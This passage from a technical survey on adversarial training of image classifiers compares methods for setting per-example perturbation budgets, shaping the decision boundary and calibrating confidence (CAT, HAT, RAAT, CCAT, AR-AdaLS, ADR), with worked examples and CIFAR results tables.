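All six became more robust, but those that were already more robust gained less. FASTEN with the added terms still scored 3.2 points lower than CEAT, so something else in CEAT's training also matters.

#### How much the disagreement factor adds

Li and colleagues identified much of that other contribution with an ablation, removing parts of the loss one at a time. They used three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and 20 steps of PGD.

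| Terms added to the cross-entropy at the attacked input | Natural (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.51 | 56.36 |
| Squared difference | 83.11 | 59.74 |
| Squared difference with disagreement factor | 83.98 | 60.48 |
| Squared difference and clean term, no factors | 85.32 | 58.43 |
| Both terms with disagreement factors | 85.74 | 59.25 |

With no added terms, the ensemble reached 56.36%, compared with 51.44% for FASTEN under the same attack. About 4.9 points of CEAT's 7.8-point lead over FASTEN under PGD therefore come from attacking the whole ensemble and giving each network its own optimiser, and the other 2.9 come from the added terms.

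Most of that comes from the plain squared difference. The disagreement factor adds 0.7 points when the squared difference is the only added term and 0.8 when the clean term is present. Li and colleagues conclude that the factor is important, but the effects are small and the ablation doesn't include AutoAttack. The factor is also never below 1, so adding it strengthens the penalty on average. A fair test would compare it with a constant multiplier of the same average size. Natural accuracy did rise slightly in both comparisons, which favours the factor, because a uniformly stronger consistency penalty would normally lower it.

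As Li and colleagues raised μ from 2 to 6 with λ fixed at 1, accuracy under PGD rose, but accuracy under C&W and AutoAttack fell slightly.

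## How far the boundary should be pushed from each example

Weighting changes how much an example counts in training but leaves its target distance to the boundary unchanged. Standard adversarial training and TRADES use the budget ε as the target distance for every example. MMA lets the distances differ, but its threshold d_max is also the same for all images. A single target is a problem when an image lies within ε of inputs that truly belong to another class, because pushing the boundary ε away from the image would misclassify those inputs.

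Suppose each input is a single number, and the true class is positive above 0 and negative below it. A positive training example lies at 0.3, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.5. The attack moves it to −0.2, where the true class is negative, and training teaches the classifier to label that point positive. For the classifier to withstand every attack on this example, its boundary must lie below −0.2, so it misclassifies every negative example between −0.2 and 0.

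On photographs, a larger budget can reduce natural accuracy while adding little robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports results for ReBAT, a variant of adversarial training, on CIFAR-10. Raising the budget to 10/255 partway through training lowered natural accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.72% to 50.91%.

Wrong labels are one possible cause, but it is unclear how common they are. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that found that people can see some perturbations within the usual budgets, and that others change what an image shows without changing the model's answer. They don't count how many CIFAR-10 images an attack of 8/255 affects in this way. The gaps that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found between image classes suggest that there may be few such images. According to Wang, Ye and colleagues,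 these gaps are usually wider than 2ε, so the budgets around two images of different classes would not usually overlap.

### How far a fixed budget moves the best boundary

In theory, a small budget need not move the boundary far. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare two classifiers for a two-class problem. One is the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest natural error, and the other has the lowest robust error under a budget of ε. Both can be any function of the input. The comparison uses the Hausdorff distance between their positive regions, which is the furthest that any point in one region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most

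- C · √ε if the Bayes boundary has corners, and
- C · ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth,

where C depends on the data but not on ε. Cutting the budget to a quarter therefore halves the first bound and divides the second by four.

For a small budget ε, the robust error is roughly the natural error plus a term proportional to ε times the length of the boundary, so a classifier can reduce it by rounding off corners. Rounding a right-angled corner with a circle of radius r reduces the boundary term by an amount proportional to εr. It also adds natural error proportional to r³, because the area cut off grows as r² and the average error per unit of area grows as r. The robust error is lowest when r is proportional to √ε, so the classifier assigns the tip of the corner to the other class. Along a smooth boundary, such as a circle, the best position shifts only by an amount proportional to ε.

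An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d+2)) for inputs with d values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so that bound hardly shrinks as ε does. The new rates don't depend on d, although C typically grows with d.

The theorem also has conditions that image data may not meet. Near the Bayes boundary, the difference between the two class densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. There must also be some data everywhere. In a gap between classes, the boundary can move without changing any error. For a finite training set, the number of examples needed may be as high as 1/ε^(3d), ignoring constants. With ε = 0.1, this is a million examples for two input values (d = 2), and each further value multiplies it by a thousand. The theorem shows that robustness doesn't inherently require a badly misplaced boundary, but it can't be used to predict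 the displacement for an image classifier at 8/255.

### An error defined against an ideal classifier

Calibrated Adversarial Training, the method of Huang and colleagues, starts by changing what counts as an error under attack. They imagine an ideal classifier, which they call the oracle, that gives every input its true class. The calibrated robust error is the share of examples for which

f(x′) · f_ideal(x′) ≤ 0 for some x′ within ε of x.

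The ordinary robust error uses the original label y in place of f_ideal(x′). The next table applies both definitions to the positive example at 0.3 with a budget of 0.5, for classifiers that output only 1 or −1. The ideal boundary is at 0.

| Trained classifier's boundary | Robust error | Calibrated robust error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 (too far away) | 0 | 1 |
| 0 (matches the ideal) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 (too close) | 1 | 1 |

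Calibrated regularisation adds no penalty when the boundary is the right distance from an example, but it penalises a boundary that is too far away, whereas ordinary regularisation rewards the extra distance.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that the robust error never exceeds the calibrated robust error if the trained and ideal boundaries differ at all. Huang and colleagues conclude that reducing the calibrated error also reduces the ordinary one. The middle row of the table is a counterexample. Suppose the trained classifier matches the ideal near the data but also labels every input above 10 negative. The two boundaries then differ, yet the robust error is 1 and the calibrated error is 0. The proof needs the stronger assumption that the boundaries differ inside the budget around each example, which excludes the classifier that the new definition was meant to accept.

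For a network whose score varies continuously, the inequality holds only because the definition counts a score of zero as an error. The score is zero at the boundary, so even a network that matched the ideal everywhere would have a calibrated error on every example within ε of its boundary.

Theorem 2 adapts the TRADES bound:

R_cali(f) − R\* ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R\*_φ ) + E [ max of φ( f(x′)·y ) over x′ within ε of x with f_ideal(x′) = y ]

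Here R_cali is the calibrated robust error and R\* is the lowest possible natural error. The first term on the right is the same as in TRADES. The second takes the worst loss only over inputs whose true class is still y. For the example at 0.3, the search covers inputs between 0 and 0.8 and leaves out those between −0.2 and 0. If the ideal boundary doesn't come within ε of an example, the search covers every input within ε of it.

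The last step of the proof drops the inputs whose true class has changed, and this can make the bound fail. Suppose the data consist only of the example at 0.3, the loss is the hinge loss and the score is 10(x + 0.4), which puts the boundary at −0.4. The loss is zero everywhere between 0 and 0.8, so the right side of the bound is 0. But the calibrated robust error is 1, because the classifier labels −0.1 as positive.

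The objective suggested by the bound still makes sense without the guarantee. It trains the model to predict the original label wherever that label is correct and places no constraint elsewhere. It therefore does not push the boundary past the ideal one, but it also does not correct a boundary that is already too far from the example.

### Shrinking the perturbation with a learned mask

Since nobody has the ideal classifier, Huang and colleagues approximate the restricted search. They run an ordinary attack to find a perturbation δ, then use a second network to produce a mask M with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel value. The calibrated adversarial example is

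x_cal = x + M ⊙ δ,

where ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. Methods that shrink the whole perturbation by one factor can reach only one point on the boundary for each attack direction. A mask can reach many, which gives more varied training examples.

The two networks take turns to update. With CE for the cross-entropy, their objectives are

classifier: (1 − p_y(x)) · CE(x) + β · KL( p(x_cal) ‖ p(x) )

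mask network: KL( p(x_cal) ‖ p(x′) ) + β₁ · CE(x_cal)

The classifier's objective resembles TRADES but puts more weight on the clean loss of images with a low true-class probability. The first term of the mask network's objective keeps the prediction at x_cal close to the prediction at the fully attacked input x′. The second term, weighted by β₁, favours masks for which the classifier still classifies x_cal correctly.

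That second term is meant to ensure that x_cal still belongs to class y, but it uses the loss of the classifier being trained instead of an ideal classifier's. This loss is equally high whether the attack has changed what the image shows or only fooled the classifier. In the second case, adversarial training needs the full perturbation, but the mask still weakens it.

In the linear example with weights (3, 4), an attack with a budget of 0.8 lowers both values of the input (1, 0.5) by 0.8 and brings the score to −0.6. A mask of (0.5, 1) halves the change to the first value and raises the score to 0.6, so the answer is correct again. This calculation does not depend on the true class of the attacked input.

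Huang and colleagues show that masks for handwritten digits have low values on the digit and high values on the background. They take this as a sign that the masks protect the meaning of the image. But the classifier also depends on the digit's pixels, so masks that only lowered the classifier's loss might look much the same.

#### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracies for a PreAct ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. "Calibrated, PGD" and "calibrated, C&W" are versions of the method that use those attacks in training, and "friendly" is an earlier method, described below, that uses weaker attacks.

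| Training | Natural (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) | C&W (%) | Square Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.0 | 51.9 | 50.9 | 55.1 |
| TRADES | 82.8 | 51.7 | 50.9 | 54.9 |
| MART | 83.0 | 52.3 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Friendly | 85.1 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 55.4 |
| Calibrated, PGD, β₁ = 0.05 | 84.1 | 54.9 | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| Calibrated, C&W, β₁ = 0.05 | 84.2 | 54.5 | 51.3 | 56.3 |

The method leads clearly under PGD but barely under C&W. The gain is more consistent on a larger network, WideResNet-34-10. There, the version trained with C&W reached 58.7% under PGD and 56.0% under C&W, compared with 55.8% and 54.2% for standard adversarial training, at about the same natural accuracy. There are no AutoAttack results.

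Huang and colleagues also use Square Attack, which needs no gradients, to argue that uninformative gradients don't explain the robustness. They write that accuracy is lower under this attack than under PGD and C&W, but it is higher in their tables. The higher accuracy better supports their conclusion, since a gradient-free attack would tend to reduce accuracy more than PGD if the gradients were uninformative.

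The mask gives a slightly better trade-off than weakening the consistency penalty. In the version trained with PGD, raising β₁ from 0.05 to 0.3 lowered accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 55.6% to 51.1% and raised natural accuracy from 84.1% to 88.0%. Lowering β from 5 to 1 gave the same robust accuracy but only 86.8% natural accuracy. Removing the mask also clearly lowered natural accuracy.

The mask also makes larger training budgets usable, as one would expect if it removes harmful perturbations. On handwritten digits, standard adversarial training did not learn with a budget of 0.4, but calibrated training with PGD did. Raising the budget of calibrated training from 0.3 to 0.4 increased its accuracy under a 100-step attack of size 0.3 from 93.2% to 95.8%, while the same change lowered the accuracy of TRADES from 92.9% to 91.6%.

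### Helper examples beyond the budget

Calibrated Adversarial Training relaxes the robustness requirement within the perturbation budget, while helper-based adversarial training (HAT) limits how far the boundary moves beyond that budget. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training causes an unwarranted increase in the margin along certain adversarial directions, and concluded that this increase hurts natural accuracy. The margin along one direction can be much larger than the input margin, so a network can have excess margin in one direction and still be vulnerable in another.

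HAT adds a third term to the TRADES loss. Yang, Kong and Kim and *HALO* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, both describe how it works:

1. Attack the image x to find a perturbation δ.
2. Double the perturbation to get the helper example, x + 2δ.
3. Label the helper with the answer that a separate network, trained only on clean images, gives at the attacked point x + δ.
4. Train on the helper with that label, alongside the usual TRADES terms.

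For the positive example at 0.3, the attack ends at −0.2 and the helper lies at −0.7. If the separate network's boundary is near 0, it classifies −0.2 as negative, so the helper is also labelled negative. TRADES discourages the model's prediction from changing between 0.3 and −0.2, while the helper term trains the model to predict negative at −0.7. The boundary should therefore lie between one and two budgets away from the example.

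This doesn't remove the wrong label inside the budget, because TRADES still pushes the prediction at −0.2 towards "positive". It also depends on the attack changing the separate network's prediction. If that network still predicts "positive" at −0.2, the helper gets the original label and pushes the boundary more than two budgets away. The helper is meant to shape the boundary, so its label need not be the true class at that point. On photographs, for example, doubling a perturbation of 8/255 may leave the object recognisable to a person even when the helper has a different label.

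*Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) reports that, on CIFAR-10, HAT reached 84.90% natural accuracy and 49.08% accuracy under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18, and 86.12% and 51.75% with a WideResNet-34-10. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, TRADES reached 81.47% and 49.14% with a ResNet-18. The training set-ups differ, but the comparison fits Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's claim that HAT improves natural accuracy without compromising robustness.

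HAT's result on CIFAR-100 is less favourable. Wang, Ye and colleagues list 59.19% natural accuracy and 23.75% accuracy under AutoAttack for HAT on a ResNet-18. In their own runs, TRADES reached 55.39% and 24.51%, and standard adversarial training reached 56.56% and 25.02%. HAT's higher natural accuracy therefore seems to come with a loss of about one point of robustness. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) makes the same diagnosis, arguing that over-inclusive boundaries make natural and adversarial examples overlap.

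### Budgets that depend on the example

A more direct way to vary the target distance is to vary the attack budget, which several methods from 2018 to 2020 did with simple rules. Friendly adversarial training stops the attack soon after it changes the classifier's answer, so the training examples stay close to the current boundary. In the table above, its natural accuracy is 2.3 points higher than that of TRADES, and its accuracy under PGD is 1.2 points lower. Customised adversarial training gives each example its own budget and uses softer labels for larger perturbations.

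#### Ranking examples by confidence

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, apply the idea to training with one-step attacks, where robustness can suddenly collapse. To find out which images cause the collapse, they split each batch of 128 images into four groups by the network's confidence in the true class, then raised the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training tolerated the larger budget on high-confidence images but was much more likely to collapse when it was applied to low-confidence images, most of which the network misclassified.

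They then divided each batch into 32 groups of four images. Lowering the budget to 4/255 for only the least confident group raised natural accuracy by 1.06 points, accuracy under PGD by 0.47 and under C&W by 0.41. Raising the budget for confident groups slightly improved robustness but sometimes lowered natural accuracy.

This seems to conflict with the MART experiments, in which leaving misclassified images unattacked drastically lowered robust accuracy. But a weak attack on those images was enough to prevent that drop, and Zhao and colleagues only halved the perturbation budget, for only 3% of each batch. These images therefore seem to need some perturbation, but not necessarily the full budget.

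The final method sets the budget of the image with rank r as

ε_r = 8/255 + (2/255) · [ tanh(r − 8) − tanh(120 − r) ].

Rank 1 has to be the least confident image for the formula to work as intended, although the paper describes the order as descending. The budgets range from 4/255 to 12/255, but the tanh function changes so quickly that most images keep the standard one:

| Rank in a batch of 128 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 64 | 120 | 128 |
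|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget (× 1/255) | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 |

Only about eight images at each end of the ranking get a substantially different budget. The method also changes the training labels of images the network misclassifies under attack and penalises changes in the output.

The following table compares it on CIFAR-10 with two other one-step methods, TDAT and FGSM-PGK, and with MART, which uses ten attack steps. All four use a ResNet-18.

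| Training | Natural (%) | PGD, 50 steps (%) | C&W (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-ranked budgets | 82.67 | 59.33 | 49.86 | 48.08 |
| TDAT | 82.46 | 55.41 | 49.99 | 48.06 |
| FGSM-PGK | 81.52 | 55.36 | 50.90 | 48.94 |
| MART | 82.03 | 53.53 | 49.68 | 47.74 |

The lead of almost four points under PGD disappears under AutoAttack, where FGSM-PGK is ahead. The method matches a ten-step method with about a tenth of the computation, but so do the other one-step methods.

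An ablation by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the varying budgets don't cause this discrepancy. Removing them lowered natural accuracy by 1.0 point, accuracy under ten-step PGD by 0.9 and accuracy under C&W by 0.3, so they help slightly against both attacks. Removing the label changes lowered accuracy under PGD by 2.2 points but raised it by 1.0 under C&W, the stronger attack. The label changes therefore make the network look more robust under PGD while lowering its accuracy under C&W. The ablation doesn't include AutoAttack.

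#### Smaller budgets for the images nearest the boundary

Wang, Ye and colleagues reduce the budget for a different group, correctly classified images that lie very close to the network's boundary. They do this because they found that weakening the attacks on these images hardly affects robust accuracy. A suitably weakened attack also improved natural accuracy. They suggest that fully perturbed versions of these images contain no pattern that generalises to new images and only make the boundary more complicated.

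Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT) first attacks each correctly classified image with a small fraction of the usual budget, a tenth in the preliminary experiments. If this attack succeeds, the image is a boundary image, and RAAT trains on it with only the small perturbation. Other correctly classified images get the full budget of 8/255. For misclassified images, RAAT can use an existing loss, such as MMA's clean loss or MART's. By contrast, GAIRAT and MAIL give images near the boundary more influence.

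The reduced budget can be temporary because the groups depend on the current network. Once the boundary is more than 0.8/255 from an image, that image gets the full budget again. The confidence ranking of Zhao and colleagues also changes during training. Both methods therefore control how quickly training requires a large distance, much like the growing budget that Ding and colleagues tested. Neither identifies images that should permanently have a smaller margin because their true class changes nearby.

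The other part of RAAT is the penalty on blended images described earlier, which comes from a condition that Wang, Ye and colleagues call Robust Alignment. Let h(x) be the response of any layer of the network to an image x, and let Δ be the perturbation that leads to the attacked image x′. For every fraction μ between 0 and 1, the condition requires

h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ · [ h(x′) − h(x) ].

Wang, Ye and colleagues present as an ideal that half the perturbation should produce half the change in every layer, but they don't optimise this condition directly. In a network that met it exactly, the logits would change at a constant rate along the attack's path, as they do in a linear classifier.

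The next table gives their results with a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. They built on the code of Cons-AT, which makes two altered copies of an image, attacks both, and penalises differences between the model's predictions on them.

| Training | CIFAR-10 natural (%) | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100 natural (%) | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.92 | 46.74 | 56.56 | 25.02 |
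| TRADES | 79.67 | 47.62 | 55.39 | 24.51 |
| Cons-AT | 83.42 | 47.72 | 58.53 | 25.39 |
| RAAT | 83.69 | 47.94 | 58.53 | 25.65 |

RAAT improves on standard adversarial training in all four columns. Its lead over Cons-AT is at most 0.3 points, about the size of the variation between runs, so most of the improvement may come from penalising inconsistent predictions across altered copies rather than from the smaller budgets. When Wang, Ye and colleagues added their method to ReBAT on a PreAct ResNet-18, natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.72% to 51.65%.

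## Shaping output probabilities near the boundary

Weights and budgets control how hard training pushes the boundary away from an example. Other regularisers specify the probabilities the network should output near the boundary. Some aim at confidence calibration, which concerns the trained network's outputs, whereas loss calibration concerns the training loss.

### Measuring confidence calibration

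The confidence of a prediction is the probability of the predicted class. For N predictions in confidence bins B_k, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ_k (|B_k|/N) · |acc(B_k) − conf(B_k)|,

where acc is the share of correct predictions in the bin and conf is their mean confidence. Here is an example with 1,000 predictions:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
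|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.07. This classifier is overconfident in every bin, so its ECE equals its overall mean confidence (0.85) minus its overall accuracy (0.78).

Good calibration does not require any margin. If a ten-class network gives every class a probability of 0.1 and is right on a tenth of the images, its ECE is zero, but every input lies on the decision boundary.

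A large margin doesn't guarantee calibration either. In the linear example with weights (3, 4), the input at a Euclidean distance of 1 from the boundary gets a confidence of 0.993. If the classifier is right on only 90% of inputs at that distance, this confidence is too high. Shrinking the weight vector to a length of 2.2 lowers it to the calibrated value of 0.90 without moving the boundary.

In practice, though, ordinary networks tend to be most overconfident near the boundary. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, ranked clean test images by the size of the smallest successful attack they could find and split them into ten equal groups. Accuracy and confidence both rose with distance from the boundary, but confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. ECE was generally largest in the groups closest to the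 boundary and near zero in the furthest ones. On ImageNet, however, the closest group was relatively well calibrated.

### How an attack changes calibration

Suppose a classifier labels 100 clean images with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 right. An attack that makes 40 of the correct answers wrong without changing the confidence creates a gap of 0.4 between confidence and accuracy. A different attack might lower the confidence to 0.5 without changing any answers, which creates a gap of 0.3 in the opposite direction. Robust accuracy would not reveal the second attack. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) studies attacks of this kind on networks that classify the nodes of a graph. In its simplified model, more accurate networks have a higher ECE under attack.

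Adversarial training generally makes networks less confident. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. The robust models were consistently less confident in their wrong answers, but not always better calibrated on clean images. Under PGD attacks, the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were more confident when wrong than when right.

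Grabinski and colleagues also report a mean ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the robust ones, but these figures are harder to use. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks typically classify more than 90% of images correctly with a mean confidence above 0.9, and the ECE of such a network cannot exceed 0.2. Qin and colleagues measured only 0.025 for one. Grabinski and colleagues warn that ECE is also hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%, which is common under attack. A network that is nearly always wrong can have a low ECE because its confidence is low.

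Average confidence on wrong answers is therefore a useful second measure. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), this was 63.77% for a baseline ResNet-18 under 100 steps of PGD. An added module lowered it to 43.78% in one mode and raised it to 87.23% in the other. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) fine-tunes a model that matches images with text, and reports both ECE and robust accuracy under AutoAttack so that low confidence alone isn't mistaken for robustness.

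Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to bound the damage in advance. For each confidence bin, they state that the gap between accuracy and confidence under attack is at most

clean gap + √( ln(2/α) / (2m) ) + L · R.

Here m is the number of images in the bin, α is the allowed probability of failure, R is the Euclidean budget, and L is the steepest slope of the confidence among the bin's images. With a clean gap of 0.05, m = 200, α = 0.05, L = 1 and R = 0.1, the bound is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.25.

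The bound is not a strict guarantee. The method measures the slope only at each image, and the confidence may change faster elsewhere within the budget. The middle term accounts for sampling error but not for correct answers that the attack makes wrong. In tests on medical images from the same source as the calibration data, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins. However, it was loose. For the two smaller vision transformers, it differed from the measured gap by 0.32 to 0.50 on average.

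### Uniform targets and rejection

Standard adversarial training requires high confidence in the true class throughout the budget. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, by David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele, instead requires confidence to fall as the perturbation grows. Their method, CCAT, searches for the perturbation that gives some wrong class the highest probability, then trains the network at that point towards the target

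λ · (one-hot label) + (1 − λ)/K, with λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε))^ρ.

The one-hot label gives the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. K is the number of classes, and ρ, set to 10, controls how fast the target becomes uniform. For ten classes, the target changes as follows:

| Perturbation as a share of the budget | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target for the true class | 1 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.101 | 0.10 |
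| Target for each other class | 0 | 0.065 | 0.089 | 0.0999 | 0.10 |

The true class remains the most probable until the edge of the budget, but from about halfway its lead is so small that a slight error in the fit can change the prediction. CCAT therefore relies on rejecting low-confidence inputs. It sets the rejection threshold on clean images so that it rejects at most 1% of those the network classifies correctly. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with ordinary labels, which keeps the network's confidence high on clean images.

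The table below gives CIFAR-10 error rates among inputs that pass the threshold. All three methods trained only on maximum-norm attacks of size 0.03, and all could reject inputs.

| Training | Clean (%) | Maximum norm, 0.03 (%) | Maximum norm, 0.06 (%) | Euclidean, 2 (%) | 1-norm, 24 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 18.3 | 59.9 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
| TRADES | 13.2 | 43.5 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 96.9 |
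| CCAT | 6.7 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 58.8 |

CCAT has the lowest error on clean images and under the two attacks in norms it wasn't trained on, but the highest under the attack it was trained on. The TRADES network has about ten times as many weights, which may partly explain its lower error under that attack. CCAT also takes unusual effort to test: on photographs of house numbers, the best single attack produced an error of 23.6%, but taking the worst result for each image across 84 attack runs raised it to 39.1%.

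Stutz, Hein and Schiele also prove that CCAT can correctly classify two points that have different labels and lie exactly ε apart, whereas standard adversarial training must misclassify one of them. This result concerns only clean accuracy. If 40% of the data lies at the first point and 60% at the second, the best fit to CCAT's targets gives their true classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8. An attack that moves the first point onto the second then produces a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.8. No threshold can reject that answer and still accept the first point's correct answer at 0.7.

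### Softer labels for easily attacked images

In Qin and colleagues' method, AR-AdaLS (adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing), the target depends on the image's own distance to the boundary. They sort the training images into ten groups by distance and give group r the target

(1 − s_r) · (one-hot label) + s_r/K,

where s_r is the amount of smoothing. Ordinary label smoothing uses the same s for every image.

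After each pass over the data, the method compares confidence with accuracy on validation images in the same distance group and updates the true class's target t_r:

t_r ← t_r − a · [ conf_r − acc_r ].

Suppose the target is 0.95, the confidence 0.92, the accuracy 0.82 and the step size a = 0.5. The new target is 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.90, which for ten classes means s_r = 0.11. Groups near the boundary, where networks are most overconfident, usually get softer labels.

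The table gives ECE on clean test images, in percentage points, for a WideResNet-28-10.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 2.49 | 6.11 |
| CCAT | 2.37 | 7.95 |
| One-hot labels, then temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 |
| AR-AdaLS, ten groups | 0.64 | 2.27 |

The last two rows differ only in the grouping, so distance to the boundary is useful for deciding how much to soften a label. The benefit was larger on CIFAR-10 images that were blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted, where using ten groups reduced the ECE of a smaller network from 9.6 to 6.4 points. The table also shows that CCAT hardly improves calibration on clean CIFAR-10 images and worsens it on CIFAR-100.

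AR-AdaLS uses attacks only to measure how far each training image is from the decision boundary, and it trains on clean images. It lowers the model's confidence on images close to the boundary but has no term that moves the boundary away from them, so its results are evidence about calibration, not robustness.

### Soft targets from an averaged model

Uniform smoothing treats all wrong classes alike, although a blurred cat may look more like a dog than a lorry. Annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR), which Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, propose, takes its soft targets from a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the trained network's weights. If q is the averaged network's prediction on the clean image, softened by a temperature τ, the target is

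λ_i · q + (1 − λ_i) · (one-hot label), with λ_i = λ − (max_k q_k − q_y), limited to between 0 and 1.

The subtraction gives the averaged network less weight when it misclassifies an input. For example, if the first of three classes is correct, q is (0.35, 0.45, 0.20) and λ is 0.8, then λ_i is 0.7 and the target is (0.545, 0.315, 0.14). The true class has the largest target probability whenever λ is below 1. During training on CIFAR-10, λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 as the averaged network improves, and τ falls from 2.5 to 2. Both the attack and the weight update use the soft target in place of the one-hot label.

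On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, ADR raised the AutoAttack accuracy of standard adversarial training from 48.81% to 50.38%, with almost no change in natural accuracy. At the end of training, when robust overfitting has its full effect, ADR raised AutoAttack accuracy from 43.19% to 47.18%. Adding ADR to TRADES raised the best result from 50.10% to 51.02%.

Part of the benefit may overlap with that of weight averaging, which helps on its own. Weight averaging without soft targets gave 49.93% accuracy, and adding ADR raised this to 50.85%. When Wu and colleagues combined TRADES with weight averaging and adversarial changes to the weights, adding ADR lowered accuracy from 51.25% to 50.59%. They attribute this to TRADES already training towards a soft target.

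Their evidence for calibration is a set of entropy histograms, which show that adversarially trained networks are less confident on images they misclassify. Confidence therefore helps predict whether a classification is correct, but the histograms don't show that predictions made with probability 0.7 are right 70% of the time.

### Rewarding a wide spread of probabilities

A regulariser from 2024 works in the opposite direction. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, measure how far the class probabilities lie from that of the true class:

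M = √( Σ_k (p_k − p_y)² / (K − 1) ).

A standard deviation would measure the distances from the mean instead. The training loss at an attacked input x′ is

CE(x′) − β · M(x′) if the answer is correct, and CE(x′) otherwise,

where CE is the cross-entropy and β is 3. The term has to switch off on wrong answers, because M would then also grow if the true class's probability fell further.

With two classes, M equals the probability margin, which MAIL uses to weight examples. If the true class has a probability of 0.5 at the attacked input, the loss raises its logit with a gradient of magnitude 2.0. At 0.45 the input is misclassified, so the regularisation term disappears and the gradient falls to 0.55. The regulariser therefore increases the gradient for examples that barely withstand the attack, whereas MAIL and GAIRAT give more weight to those that fail.

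With more than two classes, M can rank examples differently from the probability margin. The predictions (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.45, 0.05), with the true class first, have probability margins of 0.25 and 0.05. The second is closer to a tie, but its M is higher, at 0.32 compared with 0.25. For a given true-class probability, the regulariser therefore rewards concentrating the remaining probability on one other class, which MART's boosted cross-entropy discourages.

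It nevertheless improved robustness under strong attacks. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.95% to 49.56% for standard adversarial training and from 48.96% to 50.80% for TRADES. Natural accuracy fell by 0.2 and 0.6 points. On CIFAR-100, the gains under AutoAttack were 2.3 and 1.8 points.

### When confidence targets and margin objectives agree

At a decision boundary, at least two classes tie for the highest probability, so no class has a probability above 1/2. A margin objective moves the boundary away from the image rather than raising confidence at the boundary, so confidence falls to this level further from the image.

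Inside the perturbation budget, CCAT conflicts with the aim of moving the boundary outwards. Suppose the boundary is 4/255 from an image and the budget is 8/255. MMA trains at the boundary point to move the boundary further away. CCAT's target at the same point is 0.101 for the true class and 0.0999 for each of the others, so equal probabilities for all ten classes already fit it almost perfectly. CCAT may lower the model's confidence on successful attacks there, but it does almost nothing to move the boundary outwards.

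ADR's targets are compatible with a large margin because they give the true class a clearly higher probability than any other. A network that outputs (0.545, 0.315, 0.14) throughout the perturbation budget is robust there, as is one that outputs (1, 0, 0). Low-confidence targets are also compatible with a margin objective if they apply only beyond the distance it requires. When an image is ambiguous, the true probabilities of its classes are close together, so a calibrated network should have low confidence and a large margin would be wrong.

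A larger margin doesn't have to change confidence on the clean image. In the linear case, a boundary at a distance of 0.5 and a weight vector with norm 4.4 give a confidence of 0.90. Moving the boundary to a distance of 1 and halving the norm gives the same confidence.

The reported gains also suggest that robustness can improve whether training lowers or raises confidence. ADR softens the targets, while the standard-deviation term rewards high confidence, yet each raised the accuracy of standard adversarial training under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by about 1.6 points. The training set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough.

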